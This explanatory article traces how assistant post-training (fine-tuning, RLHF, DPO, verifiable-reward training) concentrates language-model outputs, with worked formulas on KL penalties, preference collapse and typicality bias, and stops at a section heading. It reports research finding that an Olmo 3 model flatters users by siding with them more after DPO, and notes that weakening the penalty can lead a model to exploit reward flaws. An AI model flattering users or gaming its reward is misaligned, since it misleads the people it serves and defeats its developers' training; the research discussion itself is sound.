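# How alignment and assistant training make language-model outputs agreeable and uniform, and what this costs in fiction and role-play

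## How a text predictor is trained into an assistant

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict human writing of every sort, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The assistant is far more useful than the base model, but its answers tend to be more alike, more agreeable to the user and more uniform in moral outlook. This matters most when a user wants many voices, as in fiction and role-play.

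An assistant asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one every time, in which the coffee files a police report because it "got mugged". *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a drawing of this example on its first page. The drawing doesn't show how often the problem occurs. The researchers' blog post about the work includes screenshots of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all telling that joke.

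### Learning to predict

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. During pretraining, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that the writer actually put next. Training thus looks for the parameter values that make the observed text as probable as possible, a principle statisticians call maximum likelihood. Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3*.

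Suppose a sentence opening occurs ten times in the training text, followed by "rain" seven times and "snow" three times. The best-scoring prediction is 70% rain and 30% snow. A model that predicted rain with certainty would score slightly better on the seven cases and disastrously on the other three, because it gave snow no chance. Maximum likelihood therefore favours matching the proportions in the text, rather than choosing the most common continuation or the best one. This applies to every kind of text, so a model that gets the proportions right can continue a sermon, a court transcript or a forum quarrel in the voice in which it began.

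A base model is awkward to use because it is trained only to predict text. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes next-token prediction as largely unrelated to helpfulness, honesty and safety. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or it may continue with more questions, because questions in its training text often appear in exam papers.

The two kinds of training now overlap a little. Ettinger and colleagues mixed instructions and worked reasoning into a late phase of Olmo 3's pretraining to prepare the model for later training. A recent base model has therefore already been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text, so a comparison of the model before and after assistant training does not start from one trained only on raw human writing.

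### Drawing an answer

A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A separate, simple procedure picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The completed text is one sample rather than a finished answer the model already held. Asking again draws a new sample, and the probabilities limit how much the two answers can differ.

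Temperature is a setting that adjusts the probabilities used to pick each token. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Lower values widen the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, until at zero the most likely token is always picked. Higher values narrow the gap. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. If post-training has moved the two to 99.9% and 0.1%, the likelier token still has a probability of about 97% at a temperature of 2.

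Mathematically, the temperature setting has less and less effect as a model's probabilities become lopsided, but it still works. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the website Gwern.net, goes further and calls the setting useless in models that have been through preference training. A high temperature also raises the chances of every unlikely token at every step, including nonsensical ones, and *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a study of repetition in more than 70 models, notes that the text tends to become incoherent. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. In top-p sampling, for instance, the system draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. Any measurement of how varied a model's answers are depends partly on these settings, which differ between studies. Jiang and colleagues sampled at a temperature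 of 1.0 with a share of 90%, while Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 at 0.6 with 95%.

Temperature also acts on single tokens rather than whole answers. Once the model has written "Why did the coffee file", the rest of the joke is almost determined. Whether a user gets a different joke therefore depends on one or two early token choices.

A plainer case than the joke is the request to name a US state. Zhang and colleagues first looked up how often each state's name occurs in a large body of pretraining text, and found a broad spread. A model that they asked directly answered California 95% of the time and Texas 4.8%, with Ohio taking the remaining 0.2%. All fifty states are correct answers, so the narrowing bought no accuracy. (The counts from the pretraining text are a stand-in for what a base model would answer, not a test of one.)

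### The stages of post-training

Olmo 3 is a good example of how a text predictor becomes an assistant, because Ettinger and colleagues released the data, the code and a copy of the model from each stage. Olmo 3 Instruct is the version closest to an everyday chatbot.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model trains on prompts paired with example answers. Olmo 3 Instruct used about 2.15 million prompts, of which some 302,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Others cover mathematics, programming, the use of software tools and requests that the model should refuse. The objective is still maximum likelihood, but the training text is now replies in the voice of one helpful respondent instead of human writing of all kinds. Other models wrote most of those replies. The Olmo team replaced older answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1,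 and took much of the worked reasoning for the sister model, Olmo 3 Think, from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. After SFT, the model treats a question as something to answer. Because maximum likelihood training reproduces the proportions of its training text, a narrow set of example answers can narrow the model's range of outputs even at this first stage.

Preference training changes the objective. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labelled to show which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these labels. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Olmo 3 uses, needs no reward model.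 It directly raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one in each pair. Both methods make answers more probable if they win comparisons, and only the penalty for moving away from the starting model still encourages matching the proportions of human writing.

The "human" in the name is often out of date. Song describes a shift from human raters to AI judges, which cost less and judge more repeatably but favour longer answers, whichever answer comes first, and the output of their own model family. For many of the Olmo 3 pairs, the team used no judge. It had a large model, Qwen3 32B, write one answer and a much smaller model from the same family, Qwen3 0.6B, write the other, and counted the large model's answer as better.

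Developers also build their own taste into the pairs. Ettinger and colleagues noticed that the better answer in a pair was usually the longer one, which teaches a model to ramble. In the chat data, they therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. The model then scored lower on mathematics at that stage, but the version that gave shorter, more direct answers won almost every comparison in the team's informal trials, so they chose it despite the lower score.

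The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A prompt comes with a checking program instead of an example answer. The program compares the result of a sum with the known result, runs code against tests or checks whether the reply kept to the required format. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Olmo 3 Instruct used about 172,000 prompts for this. Some were ordinary chat, which no program can check, so another language model scored those answers and a judge's preferences again shaped the training. The team also dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model at this stage.

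The model learns nothing from a group of answers that all score the same, and the Olmo team filtered such groups out. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on making models sample more widely, argues that improvement stalls once a model's attempts are all variants of one solution. Developers therefore need variety for mathematics and code, whether or not they value it in poetry.

The Olmo 3 data drew on WildChat, which contains a great deal of role-play. In an intermediate set of about 58,000 chat examples, the team found Natsuki, Monika and Sayori, characters from a video game, more than a thousand times each. To balance the data for reinforcement learning, they allowed any one character at most ten appearances. This was a sensible way to stop one game from swamping the data set, but it also gave the model far less practice at role-play, which its future users evidently enjoy.

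Some developers change this order or skip a stage. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside models, lists Apertus 1.5, which went through reinforcement learning before DPO and then through a further alignment stage. It also lists an experimental version of Olmo 3 that skipped SFT.

### What users gain

Post-training takes much less time than pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues put it at about nine days out of 56. The gains are still large, as their scores for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model show. AlpacaEval 2 is a chat test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and the score is corrected for length. The next three rows cover competition-style mathematics and following precise instructions.

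| Test (higher is better) | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Chat scores improve most at the preference stage, then fall by about ten points while mathematics scores keep rising. The stages of post-training therefore have different effects.

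*Generative AI mode collapse* suggests that developers accept the loss of variety because someone who reads a single answer sees that it is better, but would have to compare many outputs to notice the sameness. This is more a plausible guess about motives than a documented finding, but it fits how developers test their models, mostly by the quality of single answers.

### Four effects that can come apart

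Complaints that assistants are bland often combine several problems that may have different causes. One is that a single model gives similar answers repeatedly, as when it tells the same coffee joke five times. This is called diversity loss. Its extreme form is mode collapse, in which the model assigns nearly all the probability to one or a few answers.

Similarity across models is separate from repetition within one, since three assistants could each repeat a different favourite joke. The screenshots of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT are striking because their favourites coincide. Jiang and colleagues say that the causes are unclear, since companies do not publish their training details, but suggest shared data or contamination with text that other models wrote. The published Olmo 3 recipe illustrates the second route, because a model that learns from the answers of GPT-4.1, Qwen and DeepSeek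 can pick up their habits along with their skills. How far models converge is disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that two answers to the same prompt will resemble each other whatever ideas they contain, and that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison.

Sycophancy, or agreement with the user, can even increase variety. If one person praises a film and another pans it, a sycophantic assistant gives them opposite reviews. Sycophancy and loss of variety can also arise at different stages of training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sides with the user more than twice as often after the DPO stage as before it, and that the rate stays up through RLVR. *Where does output diversity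 collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces variety through the same family of models and finds that it drops most sharply at SFT in one line of training and at DPO in another, depending on the data. Both results come from one developer's models, so they don't show that the timing usually differs.

Uniform moral stances are a separate effect. An assistant could word its verdict on euthanasia in a hundred ways and score well on a measure of varied wording, yet reach the same verdict every time. What is uniform is the default stance, the position a model takes when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one. A model with a very fixed default may still argue the other side well on request. Sycophancy can reduce this uniformity, since a user who states an opinion first may pull the answer away from the default. Fixing one of these effects may leave the others unchanged, so an assistant that has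 learned to tell varied jokes about coffee may still flatter its users.

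## How training concentrates probability on a few answers

Each stage of training adjusts the model to raise a score, called the objective. Training usually stops before the model reaches the probabilities that would score best, but those probabilities show which way training pushes it. In pretraining, the best-scoring probabilities match the full spread of human text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same objective on much narrower data. Preference training has a different objective, and the probabilities that score best on it often fall almost entirely on a few answers.

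### Pretraining

Write d(y) for the share of the training data that a text y makes up, and q(y) for the probability that the model gives to that text. Pretraining maximises the average log-probability of the data:

Σ d(y) log q(y)

The sum runs over every possible text, and the logarithms here and below are natural. In the earlier example of 70% "rain" and 30% "snow", a model that predicts those proportions scores −0.61, one that predicts 50% for each scores −0.69, and one that predicts 99% rain scores −1.39. As the predicted chance of snow approaches zero, the score falls without limit.

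A model gets the highest possible score by matching the proportions in the data exactly. The score equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ d(y) log(d(y)/q(y)), which measures how far the model's probabilities, q, are from the data's, d. The divergence is zero when q matches d everywhere and positive otherwise. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that statisticians often describe the divergence in this direction as "mass covering". The term fits because a model reduces the divergence by putting some probability wherever the data have some.

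Next-word prediction doesn't require a model to drift towards the average, though people sometimes blame it for bland output. A model scores worse in training if it stops giving probability to less common continuations that do appear in the text.

The complaint is still partly right. A faithful model reproduces majorities, so if nine in ten fantasy stories on the web have a male hero, about nine in ten of the model's will too. Developers also train on much of the same web text, so two faithful models will resemble each other even if neither has lost any variety. And many systems sample at a low temperature, which favours the most common answer, though a user who can set the temperature back to 1 gets the original proportions.

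### One example answer per prompt

SFT keeps the maximum-likelihood objective and changes the data. Most openings in pretraining text, such as "Once upon a time", occur with thousands of different continuations. A typical prompt in an SFT data set occurs once, with one answer. The cross-entropy loss for that prompt is −log q, where q is the probability the model gives the example answer. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 50%, 0.11 at 90%, 0.01 at 99%, and zero only at 100%.

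Suppose a training prompt asks for a joke about coffee, and the data contain only one answer. Training penalizes the model for any probability it puts on a different joke, however funny. Maximum likelihood still reproduces the proportions in the data, but here that means giving one joke all the probability. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that makes the same criticism of cross-entropy, which raises the likelihood of the observed answer without accounting for other plausible ones.

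In practice, what a model learns from one request for a joke affects its answers to others, so a data set with a hundred such requests and a hundred different jokes would teach it to vary. How much variety is lost at this stage therefore depends heavily on who wrote the answers. If a hundred people wrote them, the examples vary, but if they came from one assistant model that tells the same joke most of the time, the model trained on its answers learns to repeat that joke too. The training objective still favours covering the full range of answers in the data, but that range is now narrow. Much of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came from other assistants, which had themselves been through preference training.

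Selecting training data by score narrows it further. Some developers have a model write many answers, keep those that score well and fine-tune the model on them. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this amounts to maximum-likelihood training on a new distribution with most of its weight on high-scoring answers. If the scoring favours one style, the model will learn that style, even from a large number of examples.

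### The chat template

Before passing the user's words to the model, a chat program wraps them in a template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. These markers surround the examples in supervised fine-tuning and hardly ever occur in ordinary web text, so a model can learn narrow habits that apply mainly when the markers are present.

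Yun and colleagues tested this on five small open models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave each model nine tasks, once inside the full template and once as a bare instruction. For the six tasks that involved everyday questions or stories, each model wrote ten responses to each of 512 prompts, and the researchers used a second model to measure how far apart the responses were in meaning. The other three tasks were requests for a news item, a travel destination or a book, and the researchers measured how widely 1,024 responses spread over topics, places or titles.

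The bare instruction, without the template, gave more varied responses in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short everyday stories, its score for varied meaning doubled from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it. Raising the temperature increased variety both with and without the template, but by much less with it. Asking for creativity hardly helped with fiction. On a set of writing prompts, adding a request for diversity raised one Llama model's score from 0.33 to 0.34, while removing the template raised it to 0.48.

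The conversational format matters more than the exact tokens. When the researchers replaced the special tokens with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", the responses regained only part of their variety. The researchers also measured the model's token probabilities over the first 50 tokens of its responses to 128 instructions. With a template, probability was more concentrated on a few tokens, especially near the start of a response, where a story's subject or a joke's premise is usually settled.

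More varied output is not necessarily better. A response that strays from the task also raises the diversity score, because it differs in meaning from the others. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama-3.2-3B model and found that removing the template when they ran it cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 39% to 24%, and the score for following precise instructions from 31% to 16%. Without the template, the model also did worse in a test of general chat, but better at writing code.

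Yun and colleagues also trained a version of that model from the start on plain instructions without any markers, which gives cleaner evidence. It scored 0.53 for variety on the writing prompts, against 0.42 for the version with the template, and solved 44% of the mathematics problems. So the markers are not necessary for good answers, and dropping them from training as well as from use avoided most of the drop in answer quality. However, the version with the template recommended a wider range of books. The comparison used only one 3-billion-parameter model and one data set, so it is hard to say how much of the effect would remain in a large commercial assistant.

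### The target of preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces this objective with one built on the reward model's scores. Take one prompt, and write p(y) for the probability that the reference model, the starting point of this stage, gives to an answer y. Write q(y) for the probability after training and r(y) for the reward. The algorithm maximises

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

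The first sum is the average reward. The second is again a KL divergence, but it now averages over the model's own answers and measures the distance from the reference model. A larger coefficient β penalizes that distance more heavily.

The best q follows from a few lines of calculus, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in full. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one adds a term λ(Σ q(y) − 1) to the objective, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. Differentiating with respect to the probability of a single answer and setting the result to zero gives

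r(y) − β ( log( q(y) / p(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Rearranged, log q(y) is log p(y) plus r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials of both sides then gives

q(y) = p(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best-scoring model thus multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is based on the same formula.

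*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same result differently, by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the model and this reweighted distribution. Maximising reward under the penalty is therefore equivalent to training the model to match that distribution. The target in pretraining was human writing, but here it is the reference model's output, reweighted according to reward.

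Comparing two answers, A and B, removes Z from the formula:

q(A)/q(B) = p(A)/p(B) × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

After training, the odds between two answers are thus their odds before training multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards. The rest of the argument about collapse follows from this relationship.

### Small differences in reward

GX-Chen and colleagues use the formula to work out what training would produce with unlimited computing power and no mistakes in optimisation. If the reference model gives two answers the same probability and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher, a β of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as likely as the other. A β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, makes it about 10⁴³ times as likely. The formula divides the difference in reward by β and takes the exponential, so a small β turns a slight preference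 into a near-certainty. That difference may well be smaller than the reward model's own error.

A different problem arises when A and B earn the same reward, because the reward factor is then 1 and their odds stay the same as in the reference model. This is the usual case in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the reference model gave one correct solution a hundred times as often as another, the trained model will too. Changing β makes no difference, because β only scales differences in reward and both solutions earn the same.

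When two answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which one becomes more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues built a small example with two good answers, in which the less familiar one earned a reward of 1.0 and the more familiar one 0.75. They calculated that the two would be equally likely only at a β of about 0.132. Above that value the familiar answer is more likely, and below it the higher-reward answer is. They confirmed this by computing the best policies at 0.15 and 0.10. A developer could choose β to balance one such pair, but a single value cannot balance thousands of answers with different rewards and starting probabilities.

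They also trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

The formula doesn't fully explain this result, though the result is often read as confirming it. Under the formula, equal rewards should leave the original odds unchanged, but some runs sharpened those odds until only 1s remained, and others reversed them and ended with only 2s. Something else in training must add to the collapse. Chance is one candidate. If a batch of sampled answers happens to contain more 1s, the update makes 1s more common, the next batch contains even more, and a weak penalty may do little to correct the drift.

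Other researchers attribute this concentration to the direction of the KL divergence. The divergence in RLHF averages over the model's own answers, so an answer the model never gives adds nothing to the sum. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that this leads a model to concentrate on some high-probability regions of its target and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook version of this effect comes from fitting too simple a shape, such as a single bell curve, to data with two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks with either direction of the divergence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers something of a middle position, tracing collapse to a mismatch between the target and what the model can represent.

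The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns which target the objective sets and the other how training misses it, but they suggest different repairs. Better optimisation would only reach a narrow target more reliably, so GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards to make all good answers equally likely in the target.

### Possible is not the same as likely

The KL penalty appears to guard against this concentration. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the best-scoring model does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, because p(y), the reference model's probability of answer y, times an exponential is zero only if p(y) is zero.

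But a user can't tell a probability of zero from one in 10⁴³. A machine drawing a billion answers every second since the Big Bang would have drawn fewer than 10²⁷ by now. The theorem rules out collapse in the strict sense, where an answer becomes impossible, but an answer can still become so unlikely that someone asking for a second joke will almost certainly never see it.

The penalty helps if it is strong enough. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and describes the penalty as a counterforce that needs careful tuning. But a stronger penalty protects bad answers along with good ones. In GX-Chen and colleagues' small simulations, a high β spread probability over more of the high-reward answers but also left more of it on the poor ones.

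The penalty also ties the model to the answers the reference model already favours, so adjusting its strength is not a simple way to control variety. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in RLVR, surveys recent training recipes that weaken or remove the penalty. According to the survey, these recipes can help a model reach a wider set of solutions over many attempts, but they often make training unstable. The model may then learn to exploit flaws in the reward, or give worse answers on its first attempt.

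Setting β to zero removes the penalty. If the rewards are graded, the best policy is then to give the top-scoring answer every time, as *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) observes. If the rewards are pass or fail, the objective neither rewards nor penalises variety. A model that repeats one correct proof scores 1, the same as a model that alternates between fifty. Keeping even a tiny penalty changes this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves that as β shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the target becomes the reference model with the wrong answers removed and the right ones in their old proportions. The Olmo team dropped the penalty in its last stage, so that stage's objective had no term to preserve those proportions.

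Developers stop training long before a model reaches the target that the formula describes. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat prompts, using a reward model with graded scores. Under two standard algorithms, the score for variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while the score for variety in wording rose. This is a modest loss, far smaller than odds of 10⁴³ would imply.

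### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

The rewards in RLHF come from people's choices, and people disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two early projects, even among trained raters. The way the reward model turns choices into scores determines what happens to the minority's preference.

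Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians first developed for ranking from paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a score and that the chance of a rater choosing A over B is

exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) )

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the difference in reward is ln 1.5, about 0.41. At this point the reward model's scores still accurately reflect the disagreement, because the 60% can be calculated from them.

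Putting the difference into the formula for the trained model gives odds equal to the starting odds times 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. If the reference model gave A and B equal chances, a β of 1 reproduces the raters' 60/40 split. A β of 0.1 raises 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58, so A appears about 98% of the time. The table shows the chance of A for three starting points, assuming that A and B are the only answers and 60% of raters prefer A.

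| Penalty β | Start: A at 50% | Start: A at 80% | Start: A at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 81% | 21% |
| 1 | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 90% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.6% | 94% |

A strong penalty keeps the model close to where it started, whatever the raters think. With a weak penalty, the model gives the majority's choice nearly every time. The trained model matches the raters in only one of the twelve cells, where β is 1 and the reference model was neutral. Xiao and colleagues show that the same condition holds in general. They call the extreme outcome, in which the model almost entirely ignores the minority, preference collapse. They also show that with no penalty, a split of 51% to 49% is enough for the model to give the majority's answer every time. All of this happens even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

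Favoring the majority answer can be reasonable. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, each user sees one answer, and the assistant knows nothing about that user's taste. Always giving A satisfies 60% of users, while giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies only 52%. And if the disagreement comes from careless rating rather than taste, the minority choice may be a mistake. Sharpening the majority view is therefore sensible for a question with a right answer. For a poem or a contested moral question, though, the 40% may legitimately want something different, and they get it less than 2% of the time.

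The numbers also depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so "β = 0.1" means little unless the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale. Xiao and colleagues add that reward models often overfit their training comparisons, and their scores then don't accurately reflect how many people preferred each answer. In that case, adjusting β may partly correct the error. The 98% figure is based on an accurate reward model and complete training, and a developer may have neither.

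They also drew pairs of responses from the reference model, Llama-2-7B, and found that it usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more even. Because the formula multiplies the two models' values, a large imbalance in the reference model can outweigh the raters' preferences. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the response grows.

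This finding is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it may seem. Two specific 200-word texts will tend to have very different probabilities, even in a model that argues each side of a question equally often, because each argument can be worded in countless ways. Preference collapse is a serious worry when A and B stand for whole viewpoints or kinds of story, but a ratio of a million to one between two specific texts may be normal.

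### A taste for the familiar

Training can amplify a majority preference whenever raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues add that raters may share a bias toward familiar answers, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like things more when they have encountered them before, and judge easy-to-read text as truer and better. Raters may therefore tend to pick the more familiar of two equally good answers.

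They use the reference model's own log-probability as a measure of familiarity, since a base model trained on an enormous amount of text gives high probability to conventional writing. The reward then has two parts, the answer's true merit and a bonus for being typical:

r(y) = merit(y) + α log p(y)

(Their version also includes a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out.) The weight α is zero if raters don't care about familiarity and positive if they favour it. Putting this reward into the formula for the best-scoring model produces a second power of p(y), because exp( α log p(y) / β ) is just p(y) raised to the power α/β. The result is

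q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ · exp( merit(y)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers have equal merit, only the first factor distinguishes them. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature, but training builds this effect into the model, so it persists when the user sets the temperature to 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether α is positive using HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response to which a base model assigned higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from the base version of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response one standard deviation more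 typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being judged more helpful. A second analysis, which used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, gave α values of 0.46 and 0.49.

The association is solid, but its cause is less certain. Equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, organisation or completeness, and clear, well-organised prose may also be more predictable, so part of the estimated α could reflect a reasonable preference for better writing. A stronger test would hold these qualities fixed too, perhaps by having editors write a conventional and an unusual version of the same answer. HelpSteer also records human judgments, while many developers now use AI judges or rules to label their pairs, and these might favour familiar text more or less than people do.

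Suppose two answers are equally good, and the reference model gives one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent γ is 6.7. Raising the starting odds of 1.5 to the power 6.7 gives about 15, so the bias alone shifts the split to roughly 94/6.

This figure is only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula multiplies it by the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for an answer one token long, such as the name of a US state. For two answers of 200 tokens each, the equivalent weight on the whole answer is 0.57 divided by 200, so the exponent is about 1.03 and a 60/40 split barely changes. Typicality can still matter a great deal for long answers, but the effect is easier to see on the per-token scale. If raters prefer a response that is one standard deviation more typical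 at odds of 1.42 to 1, training with a β of 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, making the response about 33 times as likely relative to its rival as before.

Typicality bias is consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues' finding that equally rewarded answers keep their old proportions, because equally good answers can receive different rewards. In the 60/40 example, the two answers are equally good, but the more familiar one earns an extra 0.57 × ln 1.5, or about 0.23. Dividing that bonus by a β of 0.1 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 10, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 15. A program that checks whether a sum is right gives no such bonus, so in RLVR the same two answers would ideally stay at 60/40. In fiction, no program can check the work and a great many openings are about equally good, so a slight preference for the familiar may be the only reason one is rewarded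 more than another.

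## How much variety is lost, and at which training stage

The formulas in the last section show which way training pushes a model. Experiments are needed to measure how far it moves, and the results depend on what researchers count as variety. In the most detailed study so far, an open model lost almost two-thirds of its variety in meaning as it was trained from base model to assistant, while its variety in wording mostly held steady or rose.

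### Four ways to measure variety

Suppose a model gives four answers to a request for a metaphor about time: "Time is a river", "Time flows like a stream", "The hours run past like water" and "Time is a thief". The wording varies, but three of the four answers compare time to flowing water.

The simplest measures of lexical diversity, or variety in wording, count distinct sequences of words. These answers contain 15 pairs of neighbouring words, 13 of them distinct, so the set scores high. Longer texts repeat common phrases more often, so researchers usually adjust the count for length.

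Researchers measure semantic diversity, or variety in meaning, with a separate model that turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the similarity of their lists, and the score for a set of answers is the average distance over all pairs. If the model gave the three water metaphors identical lists and the thief a list with no similarity to theirs, three of the six pairs would have a distance of 0 and three a distance of 1, so the score would be 0.5.

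An average distance is hard to picture. Some researchers therefore convert the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers, called the Vendi score. When the answers fall into clear-cut groups, the formula reduces to

exp( −Σ s log s )

where s is the share of the answers in each group. Shares of three-quarters and one-quarter give about 1.75, which is below 2 because one idea is more common than the other. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen wholly unrelated ones score 16.

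Embeddings can miss disagreement, because two essays on euthanasia may reach opposite conclusions but have similar embeddings if they share most of their vocabulary. A fourth measure uses a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Answers that imply each other score near 0, unrelated answers near 1, and answers that mostly contradict each other above 1.

### An early case and a mistaken cause

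Users noticed the sameness before anyone measured it carefully. In 2022 a researcher who writes as Janus, then at the AI company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a set of observations about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When Janus asked the model "are bugs real?", it nearly always replied that there was no one answer to the question, and it often gave the tokens it chose a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci, an older base model, spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

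Janus also edited the answer about bugs partway through and had the model continue from the edit. The continuation fit the edit for a while, then usually returned to much the same closing line, that each person must decide whether bugs are real. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned into gibberish before any new answer appeared. Janus found no similar tendency towards fixed endings in the base model, even at low temperatures.

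Janus blamed RLHF and named it in the post's original title. Several people then told Janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, so Janus changed the title and put a correction at the top. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which can also narrow the range of its outputs.

The following year, other researchers gave the same prompt to text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and the answers were no longer concentrated on 97. They found that, across several prompts, the base model did not consistently spread its probability more widely than the two trained models. They concluded that RLHF did not clearly tend to cause more collapse than fine-tuning did.

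That reply corrected the account of one model, but it measured only how widely the model spread its probability over the next token. A model can have many choices at every word and still always reach the same outcome. Janus recounts an example from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when a model there was over-trained to write positive text. The model steered every story it began into a wedding party, a pattern that a test of single tokens could easily miss.

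Robert Kirk and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in 2023. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Kirk's team found less variety after RLHF than after SFT. Answers to the same prompt became more alike, and so did answers to different prompts. The wedding parties are an extreme example of the latter. Later studies attributed sameness in stories to DPO and sameness in reasoning to SFT. These findings are hard to compare because studies that change the training method often change the training data too.

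### One model family, stage by stage

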